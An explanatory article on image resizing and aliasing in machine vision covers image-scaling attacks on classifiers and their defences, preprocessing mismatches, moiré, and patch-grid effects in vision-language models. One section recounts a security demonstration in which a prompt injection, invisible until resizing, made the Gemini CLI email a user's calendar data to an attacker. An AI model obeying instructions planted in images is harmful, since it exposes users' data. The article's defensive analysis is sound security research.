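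Take a mostly dark row, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white:

10, 10, 200, 10, 10, 10, 200, 10.

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each group of four. If it copies the third pixel in each group, both new pixels have the value 200, and the dark row becomes bright. Area resizing averages each group, giving every pixel a weight of 1/4, so both new pixels have the value 57.5.

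A whole picture needs one table for each direction. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write this as

D = L S R

where S is the large picture, D is the small one, L combines pixels vertically and R combines them horizontally. When nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks a picture by 4 in each direction, it reads only one pixel in 16. Those pixels alone decide the result, and the other 15 could have any values at all, so many different photographs become identical after resizing. If the pixel that the program reads in each block has the value 200 and its 15 neighbours have the value 10, the small picture is a uniform 200. Area resizing would make it about 22.

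Other methods read a window of pixels around each sampling point and give those near the centre more weight. Bilinear resizing uses weights that fall in a straight line to zero at the window's edge, and bicubic resizing uses a wider, curved profile. If the window is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor β in both directions, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

σ² / β².

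When an image shrinks by a factor of 4 in each dimension, 1/16 of its pixels affect the result with nearest-neighbour resizing, where the window width σ is one pixel, and 1/4 do with a window two pixels wide. When a large photograph shrinks by a factor of 18, a two-pixel window uses just over 1 per cent of its pixels.

A window that narrow barely works as an anti-aliasing filter, because it skips most of the pixels between one sampling point and the next.

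### Pictures that change when they shrink

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can exploit the pixels ignored during resizing. They made a picture of 672 by 224 pixels that looks like a sheep to a person. A sample classifier that came with the software framework Caffe shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, which turned it into a picture of a wolf, and labelled it "White Wolf". Baidu's online image-recognition service labelled another of their sheep pictures "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

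The researchers also report successful attacks on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent. These companies do not publish how they resize pictures, but most software uses one of a few standard methods and input sizes, so the researchers could find the right combination by trial and error.

The attacker starts with a source picture S, which people should recognise, and a target picture T, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ to the source that makes it shrink to the target:

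minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Here ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and ε is a small tolerance. A small total change hides the attack from people, and the condition on the shrunken picture determines what the model receives. Pixels with zero weight do not need to change.

An adversarial perturbation usually depends on a particular model's weights, whereas an image-scaling attack depends only on the resizing method and the input size, so it would work even on a model that resists every adversarial perturbation. In the sheep example, the classifier correctly labelled the image it received, which showed a wolf.

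Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing and trace it to the ratio between the shrinking factor (β) and the window width (σ). In their example, a cat hidden in another picture was invisible at full size when the shrinking factor was 4 and the window was one pixel wide. When they reduced the factor to 1.3, the full-size picture became a visible mixture of both images. Widening the window to two pixels, with the factor still at 4, also exposed the cat.

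They then read the source code of three libraries that engineers commonly use to prepare images. The table gives the window width σ for each method, in pixels of the large image.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Pillow widens the window in proportion to β for every method except nearest neighbour. OpenCV and TensorFlow did so only for area resizing. Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch all used bilinear resizing by default, but PyTorch relied on Pillow and so blurred images properly, while Caffe and TensorFlow hardly blurred them. The versions in the table are several years old, and later ones may behave differently.

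To test the attack, Quiring and colleagues paired 600 ImageNet photographs with targets from other classes, using shrinking factors from 2 to 10. With every vulnerable resizing method, they could produce a small picture that the classifier labelled as the target. The attack also worked on Pillow despite its wider windows, although the success rate for its bilinear method was lower, at 87 per cent.

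When 36 people examined the full-size pictures, they missed the hidden image in most cases with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the factor exceeded 5. They always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attack had to change so many pixels.

### How well the defences hold

The simplest defence is to use a resizing method that reads every pixel. Quiring and colleagues tested this against attackers who adapted to the defence. In the tests on Pillow, they let the attack change two pixels freely and the others by no more than 10 brightness levels, which should have made the hidden picture harder to notice. The attack failed on all 120 pictures with bilinear resizing and on all but one with bicubic. In the exception, the picture the attacker was trying to hide was plainly visible.

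An attacker can always make area resizing produce a chosen target picture, since changing enough pixels will set any average. But this usually meant changing about half the photograph, and never less than 28 per cent. The target was visible in the altered photograph every time, even when the attacker started with the photograph that most resembled it after shrinking.

Averaging dilutes the manipulated pixels without removing them, so the small picture can still contain enough noise for the model to mislabel it. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a filter that repairs the photograph before resizing. For each pixel that the resizing program will read, the filter substitutes the median of the pixels in a window around it, excluding any others the program will read. A few extreme values hardly change a median, so an attacker would have to alter about half the pixels in each window.

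The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original label for at least 99.6 per cent of the manipulated pictures. On untouched photographs, at least 98.9 per cent of the labels were still correct. Attackers who adapted to the filter had no success until they changed more than 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, and changing 20 per cent already left obvious traces. A faster version, which uses a random nearby pixel instead of the median, restored between 88 and 98 per cent of the labels.

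The median filter does not always prevent aliasing. The median of a patch of black and white stripes is usually black or white, so ordinary stripes can still produce false patterns after filtering. Area resizing averages the stripes towards grey, so it is useful against both accidental aliasing and deliberate attacks.

These tests covered only attacks on the resizing step. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) points out that attackers can target the model as well as the resizing algorithm, so a system can need protection at both stages. Another defence is to detect manipulated pictures instead of repairing them. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole small image, even when the attacker adapts. Detection also worked well when the attack altered only a small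 part of that image.

Nobody knows how often the attack is used outside research. In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, who helped develop both defences, said that nobody had reported a case.

### Instructions that appear only after resizing

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated the attack on products built around vision-language models. The researchers hid text rather than an animal. The text was a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model processes in the hope that the model will follow it.

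The main demonstration used the Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. After resizing, it contained legible instructions, and the model followed them by sending the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The model could do this because the researchers had connected the program to Zapier, a service that links applications, and configured the connection to approve every action without asking the user.

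Trail of Bits reports that hidden text also reached the model in Gemini's web interface, its programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. These demonstrations came without success rates, so they show that the products could receive text that was invisible at full size, but not how reliably an attacker could make the models follow it.

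The software around the model shrank large uploads before passing them on, so the model received a smaller picture than the one the user uploaded. Many newer models no longer require one fixed input size, but the systems that contain them may still limit image size. The Gemini CLI had no preview, so the user could not check the smaller picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed only the full-size original, which could give a careful user false confidence.

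Google's response is available only second-hand, from AllMind AI, a site that analyses market news. According to the site, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk depended on a user switching off safeguards and was not a vulnerability in the default configuration. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of the Zapier connection, which set the Gemini CLI to trust that connection. Both statements could be accurate, since they concern the defaults of different products. The two companies disagree about whether the model should have had permission to act, but in the reported reply Google does not dispute that the model received a picture the user had never seen.

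Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a system has to transform a picture, it should show the user the exact version that the model will receive, including in command-line tools. The company considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. That would also limit the damage from instructions printed visibly in the picture.

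The company advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area resizing. Their results are a good reason to prefer area resizing, but do not prove that it would expose every hidden instruction. The researchers tested whether people noticed a photograph of one object hidden in a photograph of another, and hiding a few words of text may need fewer changes than hiding a whole photograph.

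### When training and use rely on different software

Engineers often train a network with one image library and run it with another. A phone or a specialised chip may have its own routine for opening and resizing pictures. The resulting differences in the image are usually too small for a person to notice, but they can change the label the network assigns.

An image can change even before it is resized. A JPEG file divides an image into small blocks and stores each block as the strengths of a set of waves, which a program called a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use faster, less exact arithmetic, so the same file can produce slightly different pixel values in different decoders. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) introduced a test set covering three decoders and six resizing methods. The test set stores the prepared images as raw numbers so that other researchers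 can repeat the tests exactly.

*SysNoise* (2023) extended the comparison to more than 20 networks. The researchers trained each network on ImageNet with NVIDIA's DALI library, then measured its accuracy with other decoders and up to 11 resizing methods. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of these networks lost.

| Network | Usual accuracy (%) | Average loss, other decoders | Average loss, other resizers | Largest loss, other resizers |
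|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.94 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 3.14 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.83 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 3.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

MCUNet, which lost the most, is a tiny network for cheap microcontrollers, where engineers have the least choice of software. Within a family, larger networks generally lost less. The two transformers at the bottom of the table lost little when the resizer changed, but they were more sensitive than CNNs to a change in how the software encodes colour. Switching decoders made almost no difference to a network that draws boxes around objects, while switching resizers lowered its score by up to 3.15 points.

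These losses in accuracy understate how many labels changed. If a new resizer corrects 2 per cent of the labels and makes another 3 per cent wrong, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, although 5 per cent of the labels have changed.

The researchers also found where the loss comes from by training copies of a ResNet-50 with different resizing methods and testing each copy with all of them. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

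| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |

The network trained and tested with nearest-neighbour resizing reached 76.1 per cent, half a point below the one trained and tested with Pillow's bilinear method. A network trained on Pillow's smoother pictures lost 4.5 points when tested on nearest-neighbour ones. Most of that loss therefore came from changing the resizing method between training and testing, rather than from the way nearest-neighbour resizing discards pixels without a blur.

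This fits the idea that a network learns to use the false patterns its preprocessing creates, but does not prove it. Nearest-neighbour pictures are also crisper and noisier overall, and the network may simply have adapted to that. ImageNet photographs are typically only around 500 pixels wide, so they shrink much less than a picture from a phone. A mismatch may reduce accuracy more on large photographs, where a fixed window skips more of the pixels.

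The last row of the table shows the remedy that *SysNoise* proposes, which is to pick a resizing method at random for each batch of training pictures. The resulting network stays within about 0.7 points of its best score whichever resizing method is used. Randomizing the decoder in the same way nearly eliminated the differences between decoders. More general methods did worse. None of the standard data augmentation methods helped with every kind of mismatch, and training on adversarial perturbations increased the losses from new decoders and resizers. An adaptation method that adjusts the network during use raised the ResNet-50's average loss with new resizers from 0.75 to 4.67 points.

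*SysNoise* rates decoder and resizer mismatches as very frequent in practice, but this is the researchers' judgement, and there is no count of how many deployed systems have them.

### Moiré from screens and fabrics

A camera can add false patterns to an image before any resizing takes place. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each point of the sensor. In each two-by-two block, two points record green, one red and one blue. Software then estimates the missing colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing.

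Red and blue each have only one sample every two pixels in each direction, so fine stripes alias in those colours as they do after downsampling by 2. For example, if vertical black and white stripes have a period of 2.5 pixels, the green points can capture them correctly because they lie in every column. The red points lie in every second column, so they record false bands with a period of 10 pixels. The blue points lie in the columns between and record the same bands shifted by five pixels, so blue is brightest where red is darkest. If the software fills in the missing colour values by simple interpolation, the colourless stripes come out with alternating reddish and bluish bands.

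Screens cause moiré especially easily because a screen is a fine grid of red, green and blue elements. The eye blurs these together, but a camera samples them with the grid of pixels on its sensor. A small change in distance or angle shifts how the two grids line up, which changes the bands.

There is little evidence on how classifiers handle such photographs. In *Moiré Attack (MA)*, Niu, Guo and Wang (2021) displayed pictures on four kinds of screen, photographed them with three cameras from various angles, and compared a classifier's labels for the photographs with its labels for the original files. They published examples of changed and unchanged labels, but no error rate. Photographing a screen also alters brightness, colour and perspective, so it is uncertain whether moiré caused the changed labels.

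The paper is better known for much higher figures from a simulated attack. Niu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a camera photographing a screen, and added sensor noise computed to mislead the network Inception-V3. With noise of at most 4 brightness levels, the attack produced a wrong label for all 5,000 test pictures. In a separate test, it made the network label pictures "hen" 97 per cent of the time. These success rates are for adversarial noise disguised by moiré and do not apply to ordinary photographs of screens.

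It is hard to tell how much the moiré itself contributed, because Niu and colleagues did not report how often simulated moiré fooled the network without the computed noise. They compared the attack with pictures they had only rotated, which fooled the network 12.2 per cent of the time, and with pictures they had rotated and dimmed, which fooled it 16.3 per cent of the time.

The altered pictures also fooled five networks that the noise was not designed for, at rates of 93 to 98 per cent, compared with 12 to 31 per cent for four standard attacks. Noise tailored to one network rarely transfers so well, which suggests that the simulated photography caused much of the effect. However, four programs for removing moiré made the bands less visible but left the success rate at 97 per cent or higher, so the visible bands cannot fully explain the errors.

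Resizing can also remove some moiré before the picture reaches the network. Shrinking a large photograph to 224 pixels using a method with a wide window would blur away the 10-pixel bands from the example above, but a method with a narrow window could turn them into new false bands.

Niu and colleagues list fabrics, striped buildings, screens and straight hair as common causes of moiré. It is unknown what share of everyday photographs contain enough moiré to change a model's label.

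Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) also used moiré as training material. For *MoireDB*, they generated 14,230 pictures by overlaying up to three sets of concentric rings, then blended these into training photographs, expecting this to help a network cope with damaged images in general. The rings are 40 to 200 pixels apart in pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, so the patterns are drawn directly and do not come from a camera's sampling.

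Matsuo and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are counterparts of ImageNet-C made from small photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, blending in the moiré pictures cut the average error from 26.4 to 9.4 per cent. Blending in images that visualise the features of other networks cut it to 9.5 per cent, so much of the gain came from using complex pictures of any kind. The feature images did better than the moiré pictures on CIFAR-100-C, with an error of 30.3 against 30.9 per cent, and against adversarial perturbations on both sets, although the team says that its moiré pictures gave better robustness than any other method.

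On CIFAR-100-C, training with the moiré pictures reduced the error on pixelated photographs to 28.0 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent for the feature images. On JPEG-compressed photographs, the moiré pictures did worse, with an error of 41.5 per cent compared with 34.4 per cent for the feature images. Neither test set includes photographs with camera moiré, so they do not test whether this training helps a network read a striped shirt or a photographed screen.

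## Coloured grids that vision-language models misread

A vision-language model can misread a picture even when neither the camera nor the resizing program has damaged it. Its answer can depend on where the borders between the image encoder's patches fall. Researchers have measured this with grids of coloured squares, which they can draw at any size and which contain no context to help the language model guess.

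### Counting cells of different sizes

In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) gave several VLMs pictures of a 6 by 6 grid and asked for its size. Each cell was a plain square, D pixels wide, in one of eight strong colours picked at random, with no lines between the cells. With many more colours, a model could count the different colours along one row instead of finding the cells. The task became so hard with fewer colours that the models guessed at every cell size.

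The researchers tried about 40 values of D and sent each model 1,200 pictures of each size. The models' accuracy fell sharply at regularly spaced sizes, though a person would find the task equally easy at every size.

| Model | Cell sizes with low accuracy (pixels) | Interval (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |
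| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Anyone can check that the interval equals the patch width in the two Qwen models, because their developers publish the configuration. The drops also reveal preprocessing settings that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

If P is the patch width and k is any whole number, accuracy drops when

D = kP

where D is the width of a cell after any preprocessing. At these sizes every border between cells coincides with a border between patches, so no patch contains more than one colour. Hu and colleagues call this patch-size matching.

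To test each possible interval, they compared accuracy at cell sizes that were multiples of it with accuracy at all other sizes. They then shuffled the accuracies among the sizes many times to see how often chance alone produced as large a drop. For GPT-4.1-mini, an interval of 16 pixels had a p-value of 0.0001. The next best was 8 pixels, at 0.01, because every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 8. Grids of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells gave the same interval, so the total width of the picture cannot be the cause.

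### Bringing out the pattern in GPT-4o

GPT-4o showed no regular drops at first, as expected if its software resizes every picture to a fixed width S. The grid filled the whole picture, so each cell would then be S/6 pixels wide whatever its original size, and changing D would not move the cell borders relative to the patches.

Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the top left corner of a black canvas L pixels wide and varied D again. Resizing the canvas multiplies every length by S/L, so a cell ends up DS/L pixels wide. Setting this equal to kP gives drops at D = kPL/S, which are

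T = PL/S

pixels apart. With 16-pixel patches, a canvas of 448 pixels and a resized width of 512,

T = 16 × 448 / 512 = 14.

A cell of 28 pixels, for example, becomes 32 pixels wide and covers exactly two patches in each direction.

The researchers worked out that S/P is 32 from the 14-pixel interval they measured on the 448-pixel canvas, so that measurement could not also test the formula. They tested it on three other canvases. For widths of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, the formula predicts intervals of 15, 16 and 17 pixels, and the measurements matched.

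The intervals give only the ratio of S to P, so a resized width of 448 with 14-pixel patches would produce the same drops. To choose between the candidates, the team resized pictures to each candidate width before sending them, reasoning that the model's usual width should change its answers least. In the comparison of 512 with 448, exactly one width preserved the original answer for 429 pictures. That width was 512 for 320 of them and 448 for the other 109.

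The formula can be checked on InternVL 3.5, an open model that resizes pictures to 448 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches. The formula predicts drops at intervals of 14 pixels on a 448-pixel canvas and 16 pixels on a 512-pixel canvas. Hu and colleagues found both intervals, and they found no regular drops without the canvas.

### Copying out the colours

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to write out a whole coloured grid as rows of numbers, using a key that assigned a number to each colour. The grids were square and always filled a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The prompt stated the number of rows and columns, so the model did not have to count them. Most tests used three colours, so random guessing would get a third of the cells right.

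The table gives the percentage of grids with no mistake at all, followed in brackets by the percentage of individual cells that were correct.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 97.3 (99.9) | 100 (100) | 99.0 (100) | 100 (100) |
| 9 by 9 | 0 (65.6) | 97.3 (100) | 97.3 (100) | 100 (100) |
| 12 by 12 | 0 (41.5) | 94.3 (100) | 69.7 (99.2) | 100 (100) |
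| 20 by 20 | 0 (33.7) | 0 (64.4) | 0 (87.8) | 47.3 (84.3) |
| 32 by 32 | 0 (0) | 0 (34.1) | 0 (38.5) | 0 (35.0) |

GPT-5-mini read 6 by 6 grids almost perfectly but failed completely on 9 by 9 grids, although each cell in the larger grid is still 57 pixels wide. The stronger models also failed abruptly, but on larger grids.

The bottom row is less informative than it looks because some answers may have been cut off. Zhang and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and a 32 by 32 grid needs 1,024 numbers plus commas and brackets. Answers that their software could not interpret scored zero, which would explain how GPT-5-mini did worse than guessing.

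The researchers then examined the image encoders of two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They left each encoder's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the cell colours from its output. If a probe succeeds, the output must contain that information. The complete models could not copy a single 9 by 9 grid without a mistake, but both probes correctly identified the colours of 100.00 per cent of the cells in 32 by 32 grids.

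### Why alignment hurts counting and helps the probe

A 512 by 512 pixel picture contains 32 patches of 16 pixels in each direction, so each cell of a 32 by 32 grid coincides with one patch. This arrangement, with k = 1, makes models miscount, yet the probes did perfectly on it.

Zhang and colleagues found that this alignment helped. The probes' accuracy generally declined as the grids became denser, but it rose again at 32 by 32 and at 48 by 48, where three cells fit exactly across two patches. Cells well inside a patch were the easiest to read, and cells cut by a patch border were the hardest.

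The two tasks require different information. A probe has to identify the colour at a given place. When a patch contains a single colour, its token represents that colour cleanly, whereas a patch that straddles two cells mixes their colours. The researchers also resize the encoder's output to one position per cell before the probe processes it, which gives the probe the number of rows and columns, so it never has to find a border. In the counting task, the model has to find the borders, and aligning the grid with the patches leaves no colour change inside any patch.

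The studies also used different cell sizes. In the counting test a cell usually covered several patches, while *Grid2Matrix* found the alignment effect where cells were about the size of a patch or smaller. It found the effect in probes, not in complete models. Of the grids that the complete open models had to copy, only the 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 ones lined up with the patches. InternVL copied all the 4 by 4 grids correctly, while Qwen made at least one mistake in each, though it got 97 per cent of the cells right. So it is unknown whether alignment helps or harms a complete model that already knows the size of the grid.

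Perfect alignment doesn't always help the probes either. In a 64 by 64 grid, each patch contains exactly four cells, but the probes did worse than on nearby sizes such as 62 by 62, where the patches and cells don't line up. Every cell in the 64 by 64 grid touches two patch borders. Zhang and colleagues explain that an uneven grid has some cells in the middle of a patch, which are easier for the probes and raise the average.

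The probe's design may add to this dip. It applies the same formula at every cell, but the four cells of a patch share one token. Stretching the encoder's output blends that token with a different set of neighbouring tokens for each cell, and the neighbours supply about 44 per cent of the blend. The probe has to pick out one cell's colour from a mixture that also represents the cells around it, so a low score on very dense grids is weak evidence that the encoder has lost the colours.

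### Do the borders really vanish?

Hu and colleagues attribute the miscounting to patch-size matching, which they say erases the borders between cells. A patch that lies entirely within one cell is a uniform square, so its token contains no edge, and a model that counts cells by their edges cannot count them.

But patches on either side of a border still differ in colour. Suppose the cells are 48 pixels wide and the patches 16, so that each cell covers a three-by-three block of identical patches. A simple program given only each patch's average colour could find the borders by comparing neighbours. It would miss a border between two columns only if the columns matched in all six rows. With eight colours, the chance of that is 1 in 8⁶, or about 1 in 260,000.

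The *Grid2Matrix* probes show that real encoders preserve these differences. On aligned 32 by 32 grids with ten colours, the probes still read at least 99.9 per cent of the cells correctly in both models. Knowing the colour of every patch is enough to work out where the colour changes. Hu and colleagues tested different models, but one of the two probed here, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a smaller relative of the Qwen3-VL that miscounted.

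The information about the borders therefore survives, but the model loses one cue to it, the edge inside a patch. A filter in the patch embedding can respond to such an edge directly. Without that edge, the model has to compare tokens. Attention makes this possible, but the model may never have learned to use it to find borders. Photographs and documents rarely line up with the patch grid, so a model could learn to rely on edges inside patches and almost never make errors as a result.

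The design of Qwen3-VL offers some support for this reading. After its encoder has processed the patches, the model merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one that covers 32 by 32 pixels. With 48-pixel cells, three of the grid's five vertical borders run through the middle of merged tokens. Those borders should have been easy to find if a model only needed both colours in the same token, but 48 is one of the sizes at which accuracy fell. Merging apparently happens too late to make up for an edge missing from the patches.

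Hu and colleagues compare the effect to language models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", which arises because these models receive text in chunks of several letters. The comparison is inexact because the letters are hidden inside a chunk, while the grid borders lie between patches and would show up if the model compared neighbouring patches.

A direct test would keep the cells at 48 pixels but shift the whole grid by 8 pixels, half the width of a patch, so that every border ran through the middle of a patch. If accuracy recovered, the position of the borders would be the cause; otherwise, it would be something about the cell size. Hu and colleagues started every grid at the top left corner, so their results don't show which is the cause.

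In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with text. They filled pictures with more and more characters and gave them to DeepSeek-OCR, a document-reading VLM that uses 16-pixel patches. The model read short texts almost perfectly. With longer texts, the number of errors could vary widely even between texts of the same length. Beyond a certain length, the model failed completely.

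Zhuang and colleagues shifted the difficult pictures in steps of 2 pixels, up to the width of one patch, and kept the best result for each. For nearly all the texts in the erratic range, some position reduced the error to almost nothing. Keeping the best of several attempts overstates the benefit of a shift, but the same selection did not help with the longest texts. This suggests that in the erratic range the picture that reached the encoder still contained the detail, but the model could use it only from some positions. Cutting letters apart does harm, as it does with the probe's cells, whereas the borders of a grid have to fall inside a patch to be noticed.

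### How this differs from frequency folding

Patch-size matching has a different mechanism from aliasing in a ViT, although both involve the same patch grid and *Steal the Patch Size* describes patch-size matching in terms of frequencies.

When columns 48 pixels wide alternate between two colours, the pattern repeats every 96 pixels. Its main frequency is 1/96 of a cycle per pixel, a third of the Nyquist limit of 1/32 for 16-pixel patches, so it does not fold. The hard edges of the columns also contain higher frequencies, and some of those do fold, but the average of each patch still equals the true colour of its cell. The encoder therefore samples the colours without error at the cell sizes that cause miscounting.

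Patch-size matching is better described as an effect of grid phase than as folding. All the borders have the same position relative to the patches, and at that position no patch contains an edge. No false pattern replaces the true one. Folding can make two pictures identical, but an aligned 6 by 6 grid still gives the encoder different input from a 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 one.

The errors of the *Grid2Matrix* probes look more like moiré. In a grid of 33 by 33 cells, the cells move out of alignment with the 32 patches and back into alignment once across the picture. Cells are easy to read near the places where the two grids line up and hard to read halfway between them. Zhang and colleagues mapped the errors and found broad bands of this kind, which were in neither the coloured grid nor the patch grid alone.

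Grids denser than 32 by 32 exceed the patches' Nyquist limit. Alternating cells in a 48 by 48 grid, for example, have a frequency of about 1/21 of a cycle per pixel. Even so, the probe on InternVL's encoder read 98.8 per cent of the cells. The 1,024 numbers in each of the encoder's tokens evidently preserve most of this detail.

### Does the encoder or the language model lose the detail?

The gap between the probes and the complete models suggests that most of the loss happens after the encoder. Zhang and colleagues call it "digital agnosia", after a condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

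The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe was trained on 8,000 grids for this task alone, whereas the complete model had to follow written instructions and produce a long list of numbers without training on the task. Some other results from *Grid2Matrix* do not depend on this comparison.

Qwen3-VL comes in versions with 8 and 32 billion weights that use the same image encoder design. The larger version read 62 per cent of the cells in 12 by 12 grids correctly, while the smaller one, at 35 per cent, was hardly better than guessing. The difference must come mainly from the language model. InternVL's 38-billion version, by contrast, has a much larger encoder than the 14-billion one. A probe could read slightly more from the larger encoder, but the complete model's accuracy on these grids fell from 46 to 40 per cent.

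With ten colours instead of three, the probes read fewer cells in dense grids, but the complete Qwen3-VL-8B model copied 6 by 6 grids better, getting 82 per cent of the cells right instead of 70. The researchers suspect that when colours repeat, many patches look alike and the model loses its place while writing out the numbers. Consistent with this, accuracy in both open models generally declined towards the right and bottom of the grid, the order in which the models write their answers.

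Tests with other kinds of picture gave similar results. *Sophon* (2026), a set of generated questions about spatial relations, compared the full Qwen2.5-VL model with probes on its frozen encoder. The probes recovered the spatial information in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, while the model answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly. Further training on this kind of question (fine-tuning) raised the model's accuracy by about 35 points. The accuracy of a probe on the encoder's last layer rose by less than 6 points, so the training had mostly taught the model to use information the encoder already captured.

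The probes in *Grid2Matrix* read the encoder's output before it enters the network that connects the encoder to the language model, so the loss could also happen in that network. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three VLMs on twelve sets of questions. They could read the visual evidence for the right answer from the language model's middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. In those tests, the evidence had passed through the connecting network, but the model often made little use of it.

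The encoder also causes some of the errors. On 48 by 48 grids, the probe on Qwen's encoder read only 72 per cent of the cells, and its errors clustered in the same places whatever the size of the grid or the number of colours. Zhang and colleagues found many of the same weak spots in SigLIP2, the encoder Qwen's developers started from. In 32 by 32 grids, a probe could read just 75 per cent of the cells before the developers trained SigLIP2 together with a language model, and all of them afterwards. Joint training therefore greatly improved the encoder, but the complete model still could not report what the encoder had captured.

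Complicated scenes may be harder for the encoder. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning? (2026)*, probes on frozen encoders recovered counts and simple facts about local structure well, but rarely recovered a complete answer. The probes used an average over all the patches in a picture, which discards most information about position, so their failures do not prove that the encoder had lost anything.

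The evidence suggests that models misread grids of moderate size mainly because of the steps after the encoder. Both the encoder and these later steps contribute to miscounting at D = kP. The patch size determines which cells cause errors, but the encoder's output still contains the colours needed for a correct count.

### Newer models

Better models fail at a much later stage of the task. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on drawings of points connected by lines, in lattices of up to 6 by 6 points, and on small black and white or looped figures. The model had to list what was in the drawing and then answer a counting question, such as how many routes lead from one corner to the other. In 115 of its 144 wrong answers, it had listed everything in the drawing correctly. It also failed the other 29 questions when it received the drawing's contents as text, so misreading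 was not the main obstacle.

Reading the lines became a problem again in larger drawings. Liu gave the model lattices of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points and let it write a program to do the counting, which solved that part. A single reading missed 2.8 per cent of the horizontal lines and 0.8 per cent of the vertical ones. When the model read the same upright picture twice and checked any disagreements on enlarged details, it got 57 of 96 lattices exactly right. When the second reading used a rotated copy instead, it got 86 right. The errors therefore depended on how the picture was presented. Rotation changes both the direction of the lines and their position relative to the patches, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

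*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) measured how many visual tokens wide an object must be for a model to find it. The models tested included GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 needed objects to be 0.76 of a token wide to find them reliably, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29, although it receives no more tokens per picture. A model can evidently use detail much finer than its token grid.

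The number of objects also mattered, even when their size did not change. Qwen3-VL found both objects when there were two, but only 22 per cent of them when there were 96. Each object was still the same number of tokens wide, so coarse sampling cannot explain the drop. Newer models again did better. With 96 objects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found all of them.

Neither study varied the position of the objects relative to the patch grid, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cell-size test on this generation of models. Shi and colleagues give token widths of 32 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 28 for Claude, exactly twice the intervals that Hu and colleagues found. In Qwen3-VL the factor of two comes from merging blocks of patches, and the other companies may do the same. If so, the underlying patches would still be 16 and 14 pixels wide, and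 the newest models could still struggle with the same cell sizes. But these models are also more capable, so the missing edges may no longer matter.

### Averaging over several patch grids

If an error depends on where the patch borders fall, one can move the borders and combine the results. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) does this with ViTs that assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The method runs the same model four times, once with the patch grid in its usual place and then with it shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. It then realigns the four sets of scores with the original picture and averages them. Unlike the redesign in *Alias-Free ViT*, this method needs no retraining.

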